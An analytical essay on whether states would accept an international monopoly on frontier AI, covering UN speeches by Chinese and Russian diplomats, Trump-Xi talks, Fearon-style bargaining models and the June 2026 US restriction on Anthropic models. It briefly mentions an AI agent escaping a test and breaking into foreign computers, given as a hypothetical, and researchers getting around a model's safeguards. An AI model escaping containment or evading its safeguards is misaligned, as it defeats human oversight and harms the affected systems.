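China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, addressed the same Security Council meeting as Kratsios. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he argued that every country has the right to choose AI technologies, products and services according to its needs and the market. He criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and he wanted a global framework with broad consensus soon. He also warned of "digital hegemony" and wanted technology companies to accept public oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

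Fu's support for the UN fits with his defence of sovereignty, because the UN can do little to China against its will. The UN Charter is based on the sovereign equality of member states, and China can veto any Security Council order. A framework that required consensus would give China another way to block rules it disliked. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. That seems right, but China would have a large say in what the oversight covered.

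"Small circles" presumably include Pax Silica and the American controls on chip exports, and would also include an AI monopoly founded by the United States and its allies. China would probably object less to a monopoly that the UN created and in which China had a strong vote, though its statements about rights would still cause difficulty. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 contains one version of those statements, and China Daily (2024), Zhang's *China stresses commitment to promoting AI governance* (2025) and Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reported others from Fu's speeches.

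| Occasion | Right that China asserted | Effect of an international monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | All countries' equal right to develop and use AI | Equality could remain, but no state could develop frontier AI |
| Security Council, December 2024 | Use of new technologies on an equal footing | Compatible, if every country got the same terms |
| UN meeting on AI capacity, May 2025 | Developing countries' right to develop and use AI on an equal footing | Development would be lost at the frontier |
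| Security Council, September 2026 | Each country's choice of AI technologies, products and services | Only one supplier at the frontier |
| Security Council, November 2026 | Use of technology for peaceful purposes | Compatible, if access were secure |

The 2023 wording is the closest China has come to claiming the kind of right to develop that a monopoly would remove. It also ties that right to equality, but a monopoly could make countries equal without giving them the right. If the ban covered China and the United States as strictly as Chad, no country would have the right to develop frontier AI. China's officials have not had to choose between equality and development, because the restrictions they complain about deny China both.

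### A limit on China's own laboratories

Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. One of the plan's principles is respect for national sovereignty. It supports risk assessment, graded safety management and sharing information about threats, and calls on countries to help the Global South with computing infrastructure. It also backs the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI. It does not cap training, and it would not let an international body stop a Chinese laboratory's work.

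Li also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that it had 29 signatories, mostly low- and middle-income countries, and emphasises development and technology transfer. Mills describes no shared frontier programme and no limit on what members may train, so on this account WAICO is not a monopoly or a step towards one.

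Soon after WAICO's launch, Fu promised that China would consult other countries on major questions of AI governance through the UN, according to China Daily (2026). The UN can remain the main channel if WAICO deals mainly with practical cooperation and leaves rules to the UN. But China can expect more influence in WAICO, which it founded in Shanghai without the United States, than in the UN, where the United States also has a veto. Landau dismissed global AI governance through either organisation.

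In September 2026 Fu went a little further than the Action Plan, calling for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders to deal with AI's risks. A government could do all of this through national law. China already requires companies to complete a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. None of these texts accepts an external limit on China's frontier work, but they don't rule out one that China negotiated and that bound the United States equally.

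China has declined to join American and Russian talks on limiting nuclear weapons, arguing that its own arsenal is far smaller and that the two larger powers should reduce theirs first. By the same reasoning, it would probably refuse a freeze on frontier AI that left the United States ahead. A monopoly that closed both countries' programmes would avoid that problem, but Chinese officials would still ask whose laboratories, chips and staff the new institution started with.

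### Russia's preference for consensus

Russia has a veto in the Security Council but no AI developer near the frontier. At the September meeting, its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, wanted AI to be discussed between governments, by consensus and with every country included. He also asked for fair access to AI for all states, especially those of the Global South. He feared that Western countries would use their influence in the Security Council to secure their lead in AI. *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, quotes his statement at length.

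He argued that, in practice, each state decides for itself how to keep humans in control of AI. Most of his examples came from weapons, such as restricting the types of target or the area in which a system operates, so they reveal little about Russia's view of limits on training. His insistence on consensus is more relevant to a monopoly, because a consensus requirement would let any government block the treaty or later changes to the compute limit.

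### The talks between Trump and Xi

The American and Chinese governments were also talking to each other while their ambassadors disagreed at the UN. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

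A dialogue commits each government to attend meetings. An incident channel lets one warn the other, for instance that an AI agent has escaped from a test and broken into foreign computers. Neither arrangement lets one government, or a third party, tell the other what to do. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents, without giving up any control of their weapons. They signed their first treaties limiting those weapons in 1972, so such channels may help later negotiations, but they do not commit either government to negotiate.

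In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said they had agreed that AI should remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that this agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. Each president could carry it out by ordering his own armed forces to comply, without needing foreign approval or inspection.

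The change in Trump's tone still matters because it shows that his objection to a "globalist scheme" does not extend to every limit. In September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted with Xi's. By November he was willing to discuss limits with America's main rival. He may accept a limit that he negotiates himself and can later abandon. Such a deal could come before a monopoly, but it would fall far short of mutual promises to close both countries' frontier laboratories.

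The talks are awkward for China's diplomats too. In 2024 Fu told the Security Council that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, China Daily reported. China can answer that two countries may make promises about their own conduct without governing anyone else. That answer would fail if the two used their control of chips and minerals to impose an agreed limit on others.

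### Refusing others what one claims for oneself

Each government defends its own freedom to build frontier AI while restricting what others need to build theirs. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, although it has changed the rules several times. In June 2026, it also limited foreign access to Anthropic's models.

The United States can best answer by distinguishing a liberty from a claim-right. It can accept that China is free to train any model it likes and still deny that anyone must sell China the chips. The Nicaragua judgment supports this position. An international monopoly would go further than refusing to sell chips, because it would forbid the training itself.

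This answer works for chips that Americans make and sell. It works less well for American rules that cover chips made abroad with American technology, or for American pressure on the Netherlands to withhold its best chipmaking machines. In those cases the United States is trying to decide what foreign companies may sell to a third country. It can argue that an authoritarian rival with frontier AI would be dangerous. But that is an argument about which governments deserve trust, and a Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States.

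China opposes technological barriers but has imposed some of its own. In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, and in 2025 it added several rare earths. In October 2025 it announced rules that would have covered foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the American rules cover foreign-made chips. It suspended those rules for a year under a truce with the United States.

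China's best answer is that it was responding to American restrictions and has not tried to stop any country from training AI. Chinese companies have also released the weights of many of their strongest models, which other countries can use without China's permission. This is a real difference in conduct, but it may partly reflect China's position, since a country that is behind at the frontier gains from open markets and from foreigners building on its models. China's case for its principle would be stronger if it took the lead and continued to share its models.

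The two governments would object to different parts of a monopoly like Forethought's, which combines a ban on training with a trade penalty. The United States would reject a ban that foreigners helped to control, but it could hardly object to the trade penalty, given its own reasoning about chips. China has condemned such trade restrictions for years, but its statements leave more room for a common ban that came through the UN and that China could veto.

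## Why a state may refuse to rely on a monopolist for its security

The United States and China both want to keep building frontier AI partly because each fears what the other would do with it. Other countries have a similar reason to be wary of a single developer, even an international one that treats them well at first. They would depend on it for a technology that may determine whether they can defend themselves.

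### The self-help argument

Self-help is the view in international relations that states must provide for their own security because no higher authority will. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, defended it in 2000 against scholars who thought new conditions had made it obsolete. John Mearsheimer published a more pessimistic version of the theory the following year. Applied to a monopoly on frontier AI, their reasoning has four steps:

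1. No government stands above states. If the monopolist breaks a promise to a member, the member has no police force to call.
2. No state can be sure what others intend now, or will intend in ten years. Without an outside authority, in Waltz's view, "a state cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy", as The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism* reported.
3. Frontier AI may give whoever controls it a decisive military or economic advantage, so a state without it might never recover from a betrayal.
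4. A state that wants to survive should therefore not depend on anyone else for frontier AI, however friendly the supplier.

The first two steps come from the theory, but the third is a claim about AI, and much of the argument depends on it. Countries buy vaccines and oil from abroad without fearing for their survival because they can keep stocks or find another seller.

Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree about how much power states want. Waltz thought most states would settle for enough to be secure, so members might accept a monopolist that could not threaten them. Mearsheimer thought great powers seek as much power as they can get, which suggests the strongest member would try to take over the monopolist. Emery-Xu and colleagues also fear such a takeover, and they expect developing countries in particular to hesitate to trust richer ones with the institution.

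The fourth step is too strong as a description of how states behave. Japan, Germany and South Korea have relied on American nuclear protection for decades, though each could probably have built a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that smaller states accept limits on their weapons when a major power offers better protection than they could build. A broader criticism of Waltz, reported in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that more is politically possible than his theory allows.

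These alliances are an imperfect precedent for an AI monopoly. The United States has its own reasons to keep its promise to protect Japan, including its wish to contain China. A monopolist without rivals would have less need of its members' goodwill, and they might need protection from the monopolist itself.

### Why a generous offer can fail

The self-help argument relies on uncertainty about other states' intentions. But *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, showed that a bargain can fail even when states understand each other's motives perfectly. Such a bargain fails because of a commitment problem, in which one side will later gain by breaking its promise and nobody can stop it.

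In his model, two states, A and B, contest something of value every year. A's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ this year and rises to *p*₂ from next year on. War is costly, so there is always some division that both would prefer to fighting. But A will demand more once it is stronger, and it cannot bind itself not to. The most it can offer B now is the whole of this year's prize. B does better by attacking immediately if

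δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *c* is B's cost of war, measured in years' worth of the prize, and δ is the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit received next year. If δ is 0.9 and A's chance of victory will rise from 50 to 60 per cent, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.01*c*. B will attack unless war would cost it at least four years' worth of everything in dispute.

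B fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once A is stronger. Even if B knows that A has no wish to conquer anyone, it would still have to accept whatever A demanded.

In that model power shifts by itself, whereas a state that joined an AI monopoly would cause the shift by signing. Fearon's discussion of strategic territory is closer to this situation. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small Finnish islands that he considered necessary to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more. The Soviet Union attacked, and Finland lost far more land than the islands but kept its independence. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

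States often keep promises because they will have to deal with each other again. Fearon points out that this incentive fails if the first betrayal can eliminate the victim, as when one gunslinger shoots another in the back. Emery-Xu and colleagues raise the same possibility for advanced AI, where a single breach might give the cheater enough power to make retaliation impossible.

A government might also object that frontier AI cannot be shared, because only one developer can be in the lead. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems too. For example, a monopolist could compensate other states with money or territory if they could trust it to keep doing so.

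### An example with numbers

Suppose a state and its rival divide 100 units of wealth and influence a year. If both run frontier programmes, the race uses up 15 units, leaving 40 for the state and 45 for the rival. If the state closes its programme, the rival becomes the monopolist and promises it 45 a year. The monopolist keeps 55, so both gain, because the race no longer uses up 15 units. But without a programme the state can secure only 10. The monopolist can therefore cut the payment to 10 and keep the other 35 it promised.

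With a discount factor of 0.9, a unit next year is worth 0.9 today and a unit the year after is worth 0.81. One unit a year forever, starting now, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units today. The total value of each yearly figure is therefore ten times that figure.

| Outcome | State, per year | Rival or monopolist, per year | State, total value | Rival or monopolist, total value |
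|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both run programmes | 40 | 45 | 400 | 450 |
| State gives up, monopolist keeps its promise | 45 | 55 | 450 | 550 |
| State gives up, monopolist breaks its promise at once | 10 | 90 | 100 | 900 |

The state gains 50 if the monopolist keeps its promise and loses 300 if it does not. The state would therefore need to be about 86 per cent confident that the monopolist would keep its promise before the offer was worth accepting.

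A better offer would not reassure the state. If the monopolist promised 50 a year, its gain from breaking its word would rise from 35 to 40 a year, so the state would have more reason to doubt the promise.

Compensating the state in advance would take a very large payment. After a default the state would be 30 units a year worse off than with its own programme, a loss worth 300 units today, or three years of everything the two sides have. Even if the monopolist handed over all 100 units in the first year and paid 10 a year afterwards, the state would receive 100 + 90 = 190 in today's terms, far short of the 400 its own programme would be worth. And if the monopolist paid before the state closed its programme, the state could take the money and keep the programme.

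The other remedy is to penalize default. By defaulting, the monopolist gains 35 a year starting immediately, worth 350 today. If it then suffers a penalty of *c* every year from the next year on, the penalties are worth 0.9*c* + 0.81*c* + … = 9*c* today. The promise holds only if 9*c* is at least 350, so *c* must be at least about 39. The yearly penalty has to exceed the yearly gain because it starts a year later. For a less patient monopolist, with a discount factor of 0.5, the penalty would have to be at least 70.

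The example treats the monopolist as a single rival with one purpose. A real international body would have many members, some of which might refuse to cheat another member. The example also assumes that everyone knows how much a programme is worth, although nobody does, and that the state can never rebuild its programme. It measures everything in units that can be added up, but a government that regards the loss of its independence as irreparable would demand much more than 300 in advance.

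Concern for its reputation may also restrain the monopolist less than it would an ordinary company. A company that cheats one customer loses others. But if every state has already closed its frontier programme, a default may alarm the monopolist's other members while leaving them little means to punish it.

### The American restriction of June 2026

A recent case of dependence on a foreign developer began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

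On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, including Fable 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

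The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5.

The US government kept the power to restrict Anthropic's models again. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for its future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.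 A foreign customer who switched between these two American companies would therefore still have depended on the US government.

The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, responded within two days. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", adding that "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). President Emmanuel Macron of France told the G7 that the American reaction was in some respects "strictly nationalist". A European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wanted a solution that did not discriminate against partners. Both remarks appear in *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026), reprinted from Al Jazeera.

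The allies also kept asking for access. At the same G7 summit, Macron explored ways to supply the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that after the controls ended, the European Commission said it would intensify talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and a minister from the United Arab Emirates wanted trusted partners to help design future controls. It also reported that the European Union and several European governments had joined the American-led Pax Silica in late June, while the restriction was still in force. Just before NATO leaders met in Ankara in July, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States was still deciding which allies could use the models most capable of cyberattacks.

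Governments therefore hedged, talking about building their own AI while seeking better terms from the supplier that had just cut them off. A strict believer in self-help would have expected them to break with the supplier more sharply, though few could have afforded to.

The restriction is good evidence that access can stop within hours, even for close allies. It is weaker evidence about how a monopolist bound by treaty would behave, because the United States had not promised to supply anyone. The harm was limited because the cut-off lasted less than three weeks and users could turn to competing models, which would not exist under a monopoly.

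The episode does not fit Fearon's model well either. The American government did not cut off its allies to take something from them, and the order hurt American business. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their best models. A penalty can deter a supplier that weighs the consequences of default, but it may not restrain a government that hardly considers foreign customers.

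### France's bomb and Ukraine's promise

France faced a similar question about nuclear protection in the 1950s. It belonged to NATO, and the United States had promised to defend it. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the Soviet Union hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France, while the United States put financial pressure on Britain to withdraw from Egypt. France had already begun work on a bomb, but the crisis greatly strengthened support for it.

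Charles de Gaulle, who became president in 1959, doubted the American promise for a reason close to Fearon's. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, keeping the promise might mean risking New York to save Paris, and no American president could bind himself in advance to do that. The French strategist Pierre Gallois argued that a small country could deter a large one if it could do more damage than its conquest was worth, so France did not need to match the Soviet arsenal.

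In December 1962 the United States offered France Polaris missiles on terms like those it had just agreed with Britain, which placed the missiles under NATO in normal times. De Gaulle turned the offer down. The United States also promoted a NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews of mixed nationality. This did not solve de Gaulle's problem, because the American president could still have vetoed firing the missiles in a crisis. France put its own nuclear bombers on alert in 1964.

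Even this independence had limits. France bought American tanker aircraft to refuel the bombers. In the mid-1960s the United States refused to sell its most powerful computers to the French weapons programme, which helped persuade France to build up a national computer industry. France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968, but its computer industry never caught up with the American leaders.

West Germany was more exposed to invasion than France and still depended on the United States for its defense. More than 200,000 American troops were stationed there, and a Soviet attack would have killed many of them at once. That would have made it very hard for the United States to break its promise to defend the country.

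Ukraine's experience shows the risk of giving up a capability in return for assurances. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union to Russia for dismantling, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons because it could not rely on such promises. But Russia controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have had to spend heavily to make the weapons usable, so it gave up less security than a state with the same number of usable warheads would have.

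### The same argument for AI

Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. He wrote the essay just after the June restriction, which he calls "mere collateral damage of domestic U.S. policy". He starts from the premises that the best AI systems give their owners a decisive advantage and that the American government controls access to them erratically. If both are true, a country must own a frontier system or be at the mercy of those who do.

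Gallois's argument for a small nuclear force does not apply to Leicht's scenario. A few nuclear bombs can deter a country that has thousands, but Leicht thinks an AI developer that stays some months behind the frontier would not protect anyone. If the United States withholds its best systems, the developer cannot study them and its country remains exposed. If the United States sells them freely, importing them is cheaper for the country than developing its own.

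Leicht proposes a joint developer, starting with the European Union, Canada and Australia, at a cost of roughly $500 billion over four years. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees.

A joint project to end dependence on the United States would immediately face its own commitment problem, because the United States could offer a member new data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht therefore proposes that members commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form they could not recover if they left.

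The self-help argument therefore supports a national programme only where a country could run one alone. Other countries would in practice be relying on a different group of foreigners, who may also break their promises. Leicht recognises how unlikely his project is, but he still thinks the best course for now is to negotiate access and make the United States depend on its allies in turn.

### Safeguards against default

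A vote in the monopolist's council gives a state a chance to prevent a default. The vote does not help if the majority decides to cut the state off, or if the country that hosts the data centres ignores the council. Voting rights therefore reduce the commitment problem but do not solve it, because somebody still has to enforce them.

Technical control could be stronger. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss training runs that cannot start until several governments have each supplied a digital key, much as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. They think the United States and China would accept this more readily for a third party's computers than for their own. A member cheated by the monopolist could withhold its key from every later run, which would impose the recurring penalty that the example requires. But if every member had a key, any one of them could halt all progress,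 so negotiators would probably give keys only to a few powerful states. Withholding a key also would not restore the member's access to existing models.

Spreading facilities and model copies among members changes the balance of power. Fearon observes that a rising state may have reason to give away some of its new strength, because this can remove its rival's motive to attack. Suppose a state without its own programme could secure 30 instead of 10 because it held working copies and the chips to run them. The monopolist would then gain only 15 a year by defaulting, so a yearly penalty of about 17, rather than 39, would deter it. The compensation needed in advance would fall from 300 to 100.

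Having its own copy of the weights solves the state's problem in the model, as long as the state can use that copy alone. Forethought's rule that two thirds of the founders must unlock the weights protects against theft and against a takeover by one country, but a founder that the others had abandoned would have only an encrypted file. Even a usable copy would need regular updates, which the monopolist could stop sending.

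The ability to restart a programme may be the best protection. Suppose a state could rebuild in two years, after which the race would resume and the monopolist would receive 45 a year instead of the 55 it would have had by keeping its promise. By defaulting, the monopolist would gain 66.5 in today's terms, 35 in the first year and 31.5 in the second. It would then lose 10 a year for ever, worth 81 today, so it would do better to keep its promise even without any outside penalty. If rebuilding took three years, the gain of about 95 would exceed the loss of about 73, and the monopolist would default.

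On Finke's figures, a large state might rebuild its frontier AI capability within two years if it left the treaty soon after the monopoly began, but rebuilding would be harder once the monopolist had pulled ahead. To preserve the protection that rebuilding offers, the treaty would have to let members keep large data centres and train engineers at close to frontier level, and both would make cheating easier.

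Mutual dependence gives a monopolist more to lose by defaulting. The Netherlands makes machines that any frontier developer needs for its chips, so a monopolist would hesitate to cut it off. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" on this principle, in which his coalition would withhold such machines and materials if the United States stopped selling it chips. This solves the problem in the model for a country whose contribution is hard to replace, but only until the monopolist finds a substitute. It does little for Kenya or Bangladesh. The prospect of lost sales would deter a monopolist less than it deters Anthropic, because the monopolist's customers could not switch to another frontier supplier.

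States could also give up their programmes in stages. Fearon notes that disputes over strategic territory lead to war only if the smallest possible transfer changes the military balance sharply. Negotiators could lower the compute limit a little each year and continue only if the monopolist had delivered what it owed. This would work only while each step was small enough to reverse, so the last steps would need another safeguard.

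Supporters of a monopoly also reply that self-help causes the race they want to prevent. Suppose the race in the example brings a yearly risk of a disaster that ends all future payments, and that giving up the programme removes this risk. At 3 per cent a year, the programme is worth about 315 instead of 400, still over three times the 100 that the state would have if the monopolist defaulted at once. A state certain of default would be indifferent only when the yearly risk reached one in three, though a government that considered human extinction far worse than losing its income would give up its programme at a much lower risk. The danger of a race weakens the objection because the state has less to lose by giving up its programme, but it does not make the monopolist's promise more reliable.

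A race could also lead to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. A state that keeps its programme cannot credibly promise restraint if it wins, so a rival that expected to lose would, like B, have a reason to attack the state's data centres while it still could.

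Fearon is cautious about how often such fears cause wars on their own. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army, but they hoped Russia would back down, and he thinks the worry mainly made them more willing to take risks. Even so, a government that keeps its own programme for its security, rather than rely on a monopolist, has to consider how its rivals will respond.

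## What the right is worth to countries without a frontier programme

The right to develop frontier AI can be valuable to a country that is not using it, and such a country also benefits when others use theirs. Most governments have no frontier programme, so supporters of a monopoly can give the same reply to all the sovereignty objections. They can say that Kenya or Portugal would give up nothing real by promising not to do something it cannot do anyway. They are largely right about what these countries can build today, but they leave out both of these benefits.

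### Who has the chips

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the European Union's share of the world's AI compute at about 5 per cent, against 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. By its count, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, in October 2025, and the other six members of the G7 had the equivalent of 79,000 between them.

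The American and Chinese percentages are for May 2025 and come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Newer estimates from customs records look similar. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving 18 per cent for everyone else. The American lead is still growing. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts the American share of compute acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent.

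Companies own most of this hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI notes that companies also seem to own most of the national projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". So a country may host a large data centre and still have no frontier programme.

### The price of one model and the price of keeping up

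Abecassis and colleagues start from an estimate of $480 million for the most expensive training run of 2025, excluding staff. They assume the cost will keep growing 2.4 times a year, as it did from 2016 to 2024, and so reach $6.6 billion in 2028. The computing cluster for such a run would cost about $21 billion. So far the projection looks a little high. It implies $1.1 billion for 2026, but Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the record was still in the hundreds of millions in July, about ten times the cost of GPT-4.

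The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and other research. Spending has risen quickly since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that presumably pays for serving customers, but few governments could find even $10 billion a year.

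### A billion-dollar result for $28 million

The cost of matching a model that already exists falls fast. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single scale of capability. They assume that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* like this:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within each family shared a training recipe and differed mainly in size. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

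At that rate, a result that costs $1 billion today will cost $1 billion ÷ 36, or about $28 million, in two years. The table compares this with the price of a frontier training run, if that price also starts at $1 billion and grows by a factor of 2.4 each year.

| Years from now | Cost of matching today's result | Cost of a frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $167 million | $2.4 billion |
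| 2 | $28 million | $5.8 billion |
| 3 | $4.6 million | $13.8 billion |

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, so the two-year figure could be anything from $1 billion to $400,000. The calculation also covers only the final training run and assumes that the country can learn the better methods from others, but it leaves out any fall in the price of chips.

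Evidence from Anthropic suggests that good algorithms can replace a lot of compute. In December, its chief science officer published the company's training record (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), which showed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, 2026, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). That is at most five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, a much weaker model from 2023. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that the largest Claude models may have taken more.

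### Why the kind of ban matters

A treaty could forbid everyone but the monopolist from building systems above a fixed level of capability. In its first year, the ban would make no difference to most countries, because they could not have reached that level anyway. Two or three years later, a programme that once cost $1 billion might cost less than a new hospital, and Bangladesh or Kenya would be giving up a programme it could afford.

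As a rough illustration of MAGIC's falling compute limit, suppose it had started at 10²⁴ operations in 2023 and had fallen sixfold a year to hold capability constant. By 2026 it would be about 5 × 10²¹, little more than twice the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The 30-billion-parameter model that India could have trained under the original limit would need almost 200 times as much compute as the new limit allowed.

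The real reduction would probably be smaller. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. Negotiators could also measure capability more directly. Kaplan discusses limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, but pretraining loss doesn't capture the effect of later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

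Falling costs also give supporters of a monopoly a reason to want every country's signature. A system that is dangerous when it costs $1 billion to build is still dangerous when it costs $28 million, and far more governments and companies can afford to build it at that price. BackslashN thinks Anthropic's low figures are very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since smaller clusters might be enough to build such a system. As costs fall, a country's right to build at a fixed level of capability therefore becomes more valuable to it, and other countries become more anxious for it to give up that right.

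Falling costs help a country much less if it wants to keep pace with the leaders. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues use, the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would add about 0.30. A country that adopted every new algorithm but never bought more compute would fall behind by about 0.25 units a year, or more than five months of progress at the frontier. To keep up, it would have to more than quadruple its compute every year. If the treaty's limit rose with the frontier, so that states could build anything somewhat behind the monopolist, the reply that most countries give up nothing real would be close to correct, because they could not have reached what the treaty forbade.

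### What an option is worth

Even a country that would lose money by building a frontier programme now may have good reason to keep the right to build one later. Suppose a programme costs $20 billion and brings benefits of $5 billion if foreign suppliers remain reliable, or $100 billion if they cut the country off. The government puts the chance of a cut-off at 10 per cent.

Building now has an expected benefit of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = $14.5 billion and costs $20 billion, so it loses $5.5 billion on average. If the country waits and builds only after a cut-off, the expected gain is 0.1 × (100 − 20) = $8 billion. A treaty that banned the programme would take away this $8 billion, although the country has no programme and will probably never want one.

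The example assumes that a country can build successfully when it needs to. If it had only an even chance of success, the option would be worth 0.1 × (50 − 20) = $3 billion. With a one-in-five chance, the option would be worth nothing, because the expected benefit would only equal the cost. The right may therefore have little value as an option for a country without engineers, electricity or access to chips.

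Australia and Canada made a similar judgement about uranium when they refused to renounce enrichment plants they did not have. But they had good engineers and their own uranium. Abecassis and colleagues warn that countries which start late in AI risk lasting weakness, because the leaders will have the talent and the chips. They use option value to argue for starting a programme now, since the infrastructure would be useful even if AI stopped improving. This argument supports investing in a programme more than it supports keeping a right without using it.

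### Something to bargain with, and something to learn

A country can also use its right in negotiations without planning to exercise it. A company that may not train frontier models in the United States might move to a country outside the treaty, so the monopoly needs agreement from any country that could host the company, even one with no leading AI developer of its own. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil.

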